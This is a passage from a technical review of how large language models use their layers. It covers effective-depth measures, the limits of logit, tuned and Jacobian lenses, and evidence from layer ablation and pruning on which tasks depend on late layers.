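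A small increase might not have shown up in the sample. More importantly, the score measures a layer's importance by its effect on later tokens. It therefore leaves out any extra effect the late layers have on the current token's prediction when a question is hard, although that prediction is what these layers mostly affect.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways: the point where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, the point where the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum, and the point where the two predictions' top five tokens overlap by more than 30%. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models reached these points at the following fractions of their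 depth:

| Model | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28 layers) | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B (28 layers) | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B (48 layers) | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B (64 layers) | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By each measure, the fraction changes little or rises slightly with model size. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use more layers but not a larger share of them.

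They also compared some models with versions trained on long chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and found no significant increase in effective depth. These versions seem to reason better because they write more intermediate steps. Each step becomes part of the text and goes through all the layers again, so the model doesn't have to complete the whole chain in one pass.

Effective depth didn't consistently increase with task difficulty either. By the cosine measure, the 14B model's effective depth was 27 layers on a test of common sense, 32 on GSM8K and 30 on problems from a high-school mathematics competition.

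The three measures imply very different amounts of underused depth, though. In the 32B model, about a quarter of the layers come after the point where the cosine turns positive, but only a twentieth come after the point where the top five tokens begin to overlap. The overlap result is not evidence that the second half is refining a finished prediction, unless the prediction exists earlier in a form that the logit lens can't read. The measures are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one small reasoning model, the KL measure gave an effective depth of 20 and 24 layers on two tasks but 1 layer on GSM8K.

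In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that models use more depth on harder questions. They used short stories about families, in which a model must combine 2 to 10 stated relations to work out how two people are related. The answer is always a single token such as "grandson", so easy tokens in a longer answer can't hide the effect. They generated 100 stories for each number of relations and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

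In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers first appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models mostly showed no such difference, but they also did poorly on the task.

Curth and colleagues also patched hidden states, using about 30 stories per condition. For longer chains, information from the stated relations generally spread to other tokens over more layers, but this was because the spread began earlier in the network. The patching therefore shows that depth use can vary with difficulty, but not that the late layers do the extra integration.

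### Deeper models take smaller steps

To see what additional layers do, Csordás and colleagues compared the Qwen 2.5 1.5B model, which has 28 layers, with the 14B model, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. This required 1,344 maps, and they compared only one pair of models because of the compute needed.

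The smaller model's states best predicted the larger model's layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 would correspond roughly to layer 24 of 48. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the smaller model's states should have failed to predict many of its layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is mostly a stretched version of the smaller one.

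However, the best match can still be poor. A larger model could follow the same broad sequence and also compute things at each stage that the smaller one can't. These would appear only in the part of the larger model's state that the map fails to predict. Some correspondence in relative depth is also likely because both models start from tokens and end with predictions.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti et al., 2026) found more evidence that deeper models take smaller steps at each layer. In the Pythia models, the first and last layers rotate the residual stream by large angles, while most layers in between rotate it by similar small ones. The average angle is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

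Liu and colleagues propose that most layers act like members of an ensemble, each making a similar contribution with its own error. If the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over $\ell$ layers is

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{l=1}^{\ell} \varepsilon_l\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\ell}.$$

Each new layer lowers the error, but by less than the one before. Going from 40 to 80 layers lowers it half as much as going from 20 to 40, despite adding twice as many layers. Using data from about 200 training runs, Liu and colleagues estimated that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls as $\ell^{-1.2 \pm 0.3}$, which is consistent with the formula's $1/\ell$.

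They call this way of using depth "inefficient yet robust". It would explain why deeper models keep improving and why removing one layer often does little damage. But their evidence that the layers are averaging, rather than taking some other kind of small step, comes largely from toy networks without attention, which can't show how layers integrate information from different tokens. And since they find similar small steps throughout the middle of the network, their account isn't specific to the second half.

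### Whether refinement is a waste

Csordás and colleagues find it surprising that models seem to use half their layers to match a probability distribution. They grant that exact probabilities might be useful for language modelling, but argue that only the few most likely tokens matter for solving tasks. In their view, the model would do better to use those layers to integrate more information or combine more intermediate results.

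The main reply is that training rewards accurate probabilities. If the next token $w$ follows a true distribution $P$ and the model predicts $Q$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\big[-\log Q(w)\big] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

No model can reduce the first term, the entropy of the text itself. The second term reaches zero only when every probability is right, so a correction can lower the loss even if it never changes the top token.

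For example, suppose three words follow a certain phrase 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% ranks them correctly, but its loss is 0.105 nats higher than necessary. Now suppose that one token in a hundred depends on a chain of inference, which would raise the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. That would save 2.2 nats on that token, but only 0.022 nats per token on average. If miscalibration like that in the first example occurred at every token, correcting it would lower the loss almost five times as much as learning the inference. These numbers are invented, but they show how training could favour refinement over the deeper reasoning that a user might prefer. Gromov and colleagues' pruned models lost their ability to answer exam questions while their loss changed little, which suggests that the training signal for some valuable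 abilities is weak.

Accurate probabilities make sampled text more reliable and also indicate how far to trust an answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that training on this loss should often make a model's confidence in its answers match how often they are right. The late layers may contribute to this, since Joshi and colleagues found that the upper layers correct the model's confidence. In the family stories, the final layers spread the probability over more candidates, which Curth and colleagues suggest may improve calibration.

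But the same theory predicts that reinforcement learning after the main training, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer, can break this match between confidence and accuracy. The reply is therefore strongest for base models and weaker for a reasoning model whose user wants only one correct answer.

Phi-4-Reasoning shows how the two aims can conflict. On stories with ten relations, the logit lens gave the right answer in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers, but the model's final accuracy was 10%. Its top choice at the end was often a row of underscores, like the blank on a worksheet. That may be a reasonable guess about how such a text continues, but it doesn't answer the question. Curth and colleagues think this happened partly because they didn't use the prompt format intended for the model.

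Curth and colleagues also tried to make models use more of their depth. When they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the models used many more layers to move information between tokens but completely lost their general ability to model language. Models given lighter fine-tuning of the attention steps alone kept that ability and used about the same range of layers as before. They also handled longer chains than those in their training data, while the fully fine-tuned models did worse on such chains. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had no spare depth left.

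This is some evidence that layers which seem idle on one task are needed for others. But the full fine-tuning trained the models only to predict the answer token, over 20 passes through 1,000 stories, and that could have ruined their general ability even if some of their layers had been unused.

Whether a better model could make more use of these layers depends partly on why models refine so much. Csordás and colleagues note that some newer designs run a block of layers repeatedly so that the model can "think" before it produces a token. They argue that these designs are fundamentally flawed if the training objective keeps models from using more depth on harder problems, but might be the solution if the architecture is the cause. Their small experiment with MoEUT, a model that reuses its layers, suggests that architecture plays a part.

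*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that protein models also use their depth inefficiently, including models that aren't trained to predict the next item in a sequence. Next-token prediction therefore can't be the only cause. But training a model to fill in hidden amino acids, another common method, also rewards accurate probabilities, so that shared feature of the training objectives could still be responsible.

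## Whether the measurements show what the layers do

How much of a model's depth appears underused depends heavily on how it is measured, as Hu and colleagues showed with three measures of effective depth. Two of these rely on the logit lens and the third on cosine similarity, and both can misrepresent what a layer does.

### Where the logit lens fails

With $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, the final state is

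$$h^N = h^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{N} F_k.$$

The logit lens applies the output step directly to $h^l$, which skips all the later layers. This also removes any constant part of those layers' outputs, which the output step may depend on. Different layers may also represent the same information in different directions, a problem known as representational drift.

In some models, these problems make the lens useless for much of the network. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the lens produced nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top candidate for the next token was often the current token in more than half of the layers, such as a second "Italy" after "Italy".

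One likely reason is that some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score candidates for the next token. A state that still resembles its starting vector then gives the highest score to the token it started from. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) gives this explanation for the early layers of Mamba models, where even a trained lens decoded the input tokens.

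The logit lens can be biased even when its predictions look plausible. The tuned lens paper averaged the lens's predictions at each layer of GPT-Neo 2.7B over many positions and compared them with the model's average final prediction. The KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. The lens therefore favours certain words regardless of the text, and some of the apparent refinement across layers is this bias disappearing towards the final layer.

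### A lens that may finish the job

The tuned lens adds a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h^l + b_l).$$

The vector can supply the average of the missing updates, and the matrix can translate between the directions that different layers use. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only the lens, to minimise

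$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^l)\big)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own final prediction. The resulting lens is much less biased and predicts text better at every layer.

But a lens trained to match the final prediction might complete a computation that the model hasn't finished. Suppose the state at the question mark contains a direction for "Italy" and another for "capital", and no layer has looked up the city yet. The lens could learn to connect the first direction with Italian cities and the second with capitals:

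| Candidate | Score from "Italy" | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Milan | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 |

"Rome" ranks first, although the model has so far only gathered the two pieces of information it needs to reach that answer. For a model as wide as Mistral-7B, $A_l$ contains 16.8 million numbers per layer, which gives it plenty of capacity to learn such associations.

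The tuned lens paper includes several controls. The lens is trained on the model's predictions, not the actual next words, so training doesn't reward it for adding information that the model lacks. The researchers also searched for the directions in the hidden state that affect the lens most, and erased each one from the model by replacing its value with the average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more (rank correlation 0.89).

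In another test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from a different text. The lens's prediction and the model's final prediction tended to change in similar ways, more so in later layers.

These controls show that the lens reads information the model later uses, but they don't rule out the problem in the capitals example. Erasing "Italy" would change the lens's prediction and the model's answer in the same way even if the model didn't look up "Rome" until ten layers later.

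Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since found signs that this does happen. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they compared the tuned lens with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the Jacobian lens uses the average effect that a small change to the state has on the final states at the same and later positions. It therefore picks out words that the state could lead the model to produce, now or later, and isn't trained to match the next token.

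One prompt asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks, if at all, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the model had the answer before identifying the planet.

Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than either of the other two lenses, but it was the best at predicting the model's output at every layer. On the multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing either other lens's direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore describes the tuned lens as a tool for finding what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing.

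Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$, while the matrix contributed almost nothing. The constant is the same for every text, so it improved accuracy by reflecting which words are common. This raises a doubt about Gupta and colleagues' finding that early layers guess common words, because the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. Gurnee and colleagues studied different models, so checking this would require repeating their test on Pythia and Llama.

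### When a prediction appears

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* shows how much the choice of lens affects the layer at which a prediction seems to appear. The study trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32B models, the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first among roughly 100,000 tokens in about 20% of cases after layer 1 (another passage in the paper gives 28–33%). The logit lens ranked it first in only about 1% of cases in the early layers.

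The researchers divided each model into three phases. At each layer, they took the directions in which the lens corrects the state most strongly and compared them with those at the next layer. The similarity rises at first, stays level for most of the network and then falls.

| Phase | Average share of layers | Trained lens ranks the final token first | Logit lens ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
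| Candidates form | 20% | 20% rising to 35% | about 1% |
| One candidate pulls ahead | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| The winner becomes readable | 21% | still rising | 30–50% |

In the last phase, the layers' updates grow up to tenfold and concentrate on fewer directions, and the feed-forward steps contribute more than attention. The paper interprets these layers as rewriting a candidate that is already ahead into the form the output step uses. This would be a kind of consolidation that adds no new context and changes the prediction little.

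If so, a prediction that first appears late in the logit lens may have been in the state much earlier. So Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's decision layers, and the late point where Hu and colleagues' top five candidates settle, may mark where an answer becomes readable rather than where the model reaches it.

The early 20% needs just as much caution. These lenses must be using the text, since a lens that ignored its input would always guess the same token and could hardly be right that often. But after one layer, the state still largely represents the current token, and many tokens make a particular next token likely. A lens can learn that "York" often follows "New" and be right about "New York" before the model has used the rest of the sentence. The paper doesn't separate these cases from cases that require context, and it acknowledges that its evidence is correlational.

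So a trained lens may place a prediction at too early a layer, and the logit lens may place it too late. Even closely related lenses can disagree by many layers. The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces a version of the Jacobian lens that reduces the errors that accumulate when tracing effects back through many layers. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the new version shows "basketball" at "Jordan" after layer 4, while the original shows it only after layer 20.

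That post tested its lens by erasing the directions the lens found. In nearly all the models tested, this lowered accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than erasing the original lens's directions did. This is some evidence that the earlier readings are real.

The geometric study found that the last phase in the Qwen models takes about the same number of layers however deep the model is, while the middle phase expands. Csordás and colleagues found instead that a larger Qwen model looks like a smaller one stretched evenly, which would mean that the last phase grows too. Neither result rules out the other, because one method compares the directions that a lens uses and the other compares whole states.

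### Information that a model has but doesn't use

All of these lenses, and the classifiers trained by Bogdan and by Lad and colleagues, show what information someone can decode from a state. The model may or may not use that information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They started with a classifier that uses the model's hidden states to detect whether a statement is true. Then they split the state after layer 20 into thousands of learned features and removed 16 at a time while the model, prompted to answer wrongly, judged statements true or false.

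When the researchers removed features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's output, 13% of the answers flipped. Removing features that mattered mainly to the classifier flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing a larger set of 54 shared features flipped 27%. On statements the researchers hadn't used to choose the features, the gap between the shared features and those that mattered mainly to the classifier was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. The classifier's features thus had some effect on the answers, but how strongly the classifier relied on a feature poorly predicted how strongly the model did.

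Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a wider gap in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. A classifier could read the relevant variable almost perfectly after only 1,000 training steps. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing the state along the classifier's direction affected the answer no more than a random push did. The models may still use the variable through another direction, or through several positions at once, and Xun pushed at only one site.

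The layers where a classifier reads information best can differ from the layers where patching changes the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions showing the objects changed the answer, even though a classifier could barely read the count there. In the final layer, a classifier could read the count well from those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

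The final-layer result follows largely from the architecture, because no layer comes after it to pass the count on. The middle-layer result is more worrying for studies of language models, because a researcher who relied on the classifier would have dismissed states that the answer depended on.

### A small turn can matter

Cosine similarity can also mislead, because a layer can change the state very little and still determine the answer. Gromov and colleagues' distance rule has this problem, since it removes the layers that rotate the state least.

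Consider a model whose state has only two numbers, the first of which is the score for "Milan" and the second the score for "Rome". The state starts at (10, 0). Layer A adds (0, 1), and layer B then adds 20 times whatever the second number is:

$$(10, 0) \;\xrightarrow{\;A\;}\; (10, 1) \;\xrightarrow{\;B\;}\; (10, 21).$$

The model outputs "Rome". The cosine similarity between input and output is 0.995 for layer A and 0.52 for layer B, so A seems to do almost nothing. But without layer A, layer B has nothing to amplify, so the state stays at (10, 0) and the model outputs "Milan".

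The example also shows what the cosine measures. The geometric study found that updates are nearly at right angles to the stream throughout the network. If an update is exactly at a right angle and $r$ is its length relative to the stream, the similarity between input and output is

$$\cos(h, h + F) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}.$$

It then depends only on the update's relative size and contains no information about where the update points.

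*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any set of distinct examples, one can build a transformer that answers all of them correctly, but gets all of them wrong without the layer that changes its input least. That layer's change can be arbitrarily small because later layers amplify it.

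Such a construction may not be typical of real models, so the researchers also removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and tested the models on ten datasets. Layer 16 of OLMo's 32 layers looked unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average. Across the 28 middle layers, the correlation between how much a layer changes its input and how much accuracy falls when it is removed had a magnitude of 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo.

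They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure sounds worse than it is, because an exact match among 28 ranks is a strict test that random ranking would fail 96.4% of the time. The rate of substantial errors they report, 53.6%, is more informative.

These results undermine the argument that late layers must do little because they barely turn the state, but they don't show that late layers do a lot. The most striking counterexample is in the middle of the network, and the comparison left out the first two and last two layers because those layers clearly matter.

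### What happens when a layer is missing

Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring a layer's importance by how much accuracy the model loses when that layer is removed. This comes closer to showing what the layer does, but removing it also changes the input to later layers.

As in Lad and colleagues' layer-skipping experiments, removing layer 16 from OLMo may give later layers unfamiliar input, partly because it also removes the layer's constant output. The 66% drop may therefore overstate how much information layer 16 contributes.

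Later layers can also compensate for a change in an earlier layer's output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalling facts. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the most likely token. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured all the contributions again.

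In one example, they disabled the attention step of layer 18, and that of layer 20 contributed more than before. Several later feed-forward steps had been lowering the token's score, and they now lowered it less. If $d_l$ is a component's normal contribution and $\tilde{d}_l$ its contribution after the change, the total effect of disabling component $k$ is

$$\Delta = -d_k + \sum_{l > k} \big(\tilde{d}_l - d_l\big).$$

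Suppose an attention step adds 3 to the score of "Rome". Without it, a later attention step adds 2 instead of 1, and a feed-forward step subtracts 1 instead of 2. The score falls by only 1, so the step looks a third as important when measured by removing it as when measured by its direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which scales up everything that remains if removing a component shortens the state.

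The name "self-repair" suggests that other components respond to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them simply keep doing what they always do. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal, from its normal value (1) through none (0) to the value for the opposite statement (−1). They then measured the contribution $E$ of 81 components further along:

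$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those 68. These 52 push against the signal when the model is intact. Removing the signal also removes their push, which looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions wouldn't hold for a whole model.

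Earlier studies found compensating components only in the late layers. Those studies measured contributions by applying the output step directly, which becomes less accurate further from the output. They may therefore have missed components in the middle layers that also compensate.

McGrath and colleagues found that direct contributions and total effects agreed well only in the late layers, which have few layers above them to compensate. This fits the suggestion that the last layers in Lad and colleagues' study looked more sensitive than the middle ones partly because fewer layers came after them to make up for their loss.

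Csordás and colleagues' results on the second half of the network are harder to explain as compensation by later layers. If later layers had compensated for a skipped layer, their updates would have changed, but in the second half those updates changed little.

Testing one layer at a time also can't predict what happens when several are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that components with little effect in the intact model can become important once others are gone. Hinostroza and colleagues found the same for whole layers, where removing one could make another more or less important.

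Fine-tuning after removal makes the layers' original roles even harder to infer. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned the model, choosing the layers at random worked almost as well as the other methods. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 60.5 when they chose layers by accuracy and 59.6 when they chose by cosine similarity. The choice made a large difference only when they removed half of the layers, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for a random choice.

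## Which tasks fail when late layers are removed

Hinostroza and colleagues recommend judging a layer by how much accuracy a model loses when that layer is removed, though the loss depends heavily on the task. A model with a quarter of its layers removed may answer exam questions almost as well as before but be unable to write a one-sentence summary.

### Exam scores and summaries

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, were among the first to report this pattern. They removed the layers whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as their input, without retraining. In Llama2-7B, they removed layers 21 to 29 of 32 and kept the last few. The table gives scores on three of their 13 benchmarks before and after removing about a quarter of each model.

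| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | C3 (Chinese reading) | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | 43.6 → 39.6 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | 64.6 → 56.3 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Llama2-13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | 47.5 → 46.9 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 65.6 → 60.2 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

When Men and colleagues removed layers, performance collapsed only on XSum, and only in the smaller models. Performance on C3, a multiple-choice test, dropped only a few points, although they write that it fell to nearly zero on both tasks in the 7B models. They conclude that removing layers hurts generative tasks most.

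LaCo, which merges similar layers instead of deleting them, removed the same share of Llama2-7B's parameters but kept its XSum summarization score at 15.6. However, its MMLU score fell to 26.5, close to the 25 expected from guessing. LaCo therefore did better than ShortGPT on XSum but worse on MMLU, so which method looks better depends on the benchmark.

A model can also keep its MMLU score while becoming much worse at predicting the next token. In a version of Llama2-7B with compressed weights, removing nine layers left MMLU at about 43 but raised perplexity from 8 to 41. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 41 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 41 equally likely tokens.

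### How the scoring changes the result

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, directly tested whether the scoring method changes the effect of removing layers. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. For two, they compared the probabilities the model gave to answers supplied by the test. For the third, they let the model write freely and then looked for its answer in the text. When they compared probabilities, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to write, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

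One reason is that a model can choose correctly among supplied answers even if the right answer isn't its top prediction overall. Suppose that without its late layers, a model gives "Italy" a score of 4, the correct answer "Rome" 3, "Milan" 2 and "Paris" 1. If the test offers only the three cities, the model gets the question right. If the model has to write the answer, it writes "Italy". Late layers that raise "Rome" above every other token therefore change the result only when the model has to write the answer.

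Small errors also accumulate when a model writes. If each token is acceptable with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ acceptable tokens in a row is

$$P = q^n.$$

For a 200-token answer, lowering $q$ from 0.999 to 0.99 reduces this chance from 82% to 13%. The formula overstates the effect because real models can sometimes recover from a bad token, but it explains how damage that is barely noticeable in single predictions can ruin a long solution.

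Song and colleagues also compared tasks:

| Task | Scoring | Where removing a layer did most harm |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | Supplied answers | Early layers, up to 30 points |
| Looking up a value by its key | Supplied answers | First few layers, up to 80 points |
| MathQA (maths problems) | Supplied answers | Early layers, up to 6 points, with some losses in the middle |
| GSM8K (maths problems), Qwen3-8B | Free writing | Layers 6, 23 and 35, over 50 points at worst |

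They conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. But they scored the first two tasks using supplied answers and GSM8K using answers the model wrote itself, so both the task and the scoring method differ. MathQA also requires reasoning, and it showed no special dependence on late layers when scored with supplied answers.

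The GSM8K results are also mixed. Layer 6 is early, and only layer 35, the last one, is clearly late. In Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the largest losses came from shallow and middle layers.

For some attention heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing that head alone lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. The task might need the work such a head does, or the output step might fail just because the head's usual contribution is missing. In Llama2-7B, Men and colleagues found that removing the last layer's attention raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing its feed-forward step raised it to 12.35.

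### Losses that scoring doesn't explain

Scoring is not the whole explanation, because removing layers can also damage the arithmetic itself. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked which digit from 0 to 9 had the highest probability. The answer was a single token, so errors could not accumulate, and the model had only ten options. Yet accuracy fell from 96% to 37% when they removed seven of the 28 layers, again choosing those that changed their input least. Fine-tuning on answers written by the intact model raised accuracy only to 74%.

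More targeted training didn't fully restore accuracy on word problems either. Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from several models and then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after the removal and recovered to 51.5% after the training. Qwen's fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%.

To see what kinds of mistakes caused the losses, they had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from a pruned and repaired version. Faulty reasoning accounted for 67 of the intact model's errors and 66 of the repaired model's, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. Reasoning still got worse overall. The intact model gets about 11% of the problems wrong and the repaired one about 71%, so faulty reasoning rose from roughly 7% of all problems to 47%.

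Summaries recovered much better with the right training. One pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B reached only 6% of the intact model's XSum score after fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions and answers. It reached 86% when the intact model wrote the answers to the same instructions. This suggests that the collapse Men and colleagues saw was mostly a breakdown in producing text, and that summarising doesn't depend on the removed layers the way arithmetic does.

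The layers needed for arithmetic vary between models. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, arithmetic suffered most from the loss of deep layers in Qwen, but from the loss of layers near the middle in Llama. Removing some of Llama's deeper layers made little difference.

### Correct answers that start out wrong

A task's average score doesn't show which of its questions depend on late layers. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) tested 17 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to find these questions. The main test set has 278 pairs of short contexts. The two contexts in each pair differ in one detail, such as a "not", that reverses the correct answer.

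In an invented example, context $a$ is "The lamp is on" and context $b$ is "The lamp is not on", and the model chooses between "bright" and "dark". With $z_l$ for a word's score in the logit lens after layer $l$, Deng's measure is

$$m_x(l) = z_l(\text{bright}) - z_l(\text{dark}) \text{ in context } x, \qquad D(l) = m_a(l) - m_b(l).$$

Subtracting $m_b$ from $m_a$ cancels any general preference for either word. Suppose that the model ends with $m_a = 3$ and $m_b = -2$, so that it answers correctly in both contexts and $D = 5$. Halfway through the layers, it might have $m_a = 1$ and $m_b = 1.5$, so that $D = -0.5$. At that point, the "not" has pushed the model towards "bright". A model that is right in both contexts must have a positive $D$, so a negative value means that the model favors the wrong word in at least one of them.

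Deng defines the "wrong-dip" as the furthest that $D$ goes in the wrong direction between 25% and 90% of depth. It is 0.5 in this example if $D$ is lowest there. Such dips occurred even though the models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly.

A dip in the logit lens might only mean that the lens decodes the middle layers inaccurately. To check this, Deng inserted hidden states from those layers into a neutral text and let the model continue, and it produced the wrong word. The model's own later layers process the state in this test, so the wrong preference must be something they can use and not just a product of the lens. The check matters for Llama-3-8B, whose average dip was 0.72 with the lens but only 0.023 in this test.

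The test also hints at how the correction works. If the state enters the neutral text at its original depth, the same later layers process it in both texts, and only the surrounding words differ. The later layers would then need to use the original context to correct the answer, which fits the view that integration continues past the middle layers. This inference doesn't hold if the state enters at a different depth.

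Deng calls the correction "late rescue", which is somewhat misleading because it is typically over before the last third of the layers, although some answers are corrected later. In the 32B models, the last layer at which $D$ still had the wrong sign was on average at 55–59% of depth, and in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B it was at 34%.

### Which answers need the correction

If late layers correct these answers, damaging those layers should most affect the questions with large dips. Deng measured the dips in intact models, then compressed the late feed-forward steps by replacing their matrices with simpler approximations. In Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, answers with large dips were three to seven times as likely to become wrong as answers with small ones.

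Removing late layers outright had a similar effect in larger models. Deng removed an eighth of the layers and compared the average dip for answers that became wrong with the average dip for answers that stayed correct. The figures were 1.22 and 0.43 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.94 and 0.62 in Llama-3-8B.

In a third experiment, Deng kept the last 15% of the layers in place but set what they add to the stream to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, overall accuracy on the main test set fell only from 98% to 95%, but such an average understates the layers' effect on examples with large dips. On a second test set, about who did what to whom, answers changed for 29.3% of examples in the third with the largest dips, compared with 3.4% in the third with the smallest.

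When the weights were quantised (stored less precisely), the model's final margin between the two answers predicted which questions it would fail, and the dip hardly did. This is evidence against the idea that questions with large dips are simply the hardest for the model and would fail after any damage. However, the dip predicted failures not only when late layers were removed, but also when Deng removed parts of the feed-forward steps in middle layers. It may therefore indicate a general sensitivity to lost components rather than a specific need for late layers.

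How much a model relies on later layers to correct earlier ones depends partly on its training. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with an added penalty for favouring the wrong word in the middle layers, which reduced the dip in the insertion test by 70%. The model was 99.6% accurate on new questions and withstood compression of its middle layers better than one fine-tuned only on the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning gave perfect accuracy but made the dip larger.

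The scoring method also affected the results here. When Deng used short stories and let Llama-3-8B write its answer, the model got both versions of a story right 54% of the time. Comparing the probabilities of the full answers instead raised the score to 85%. In another experiment, with damaged models, up to 100% of the written answers changed, but only 3–39% of the choices between supplied answers did.

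### Reasoning in the middle or near the end

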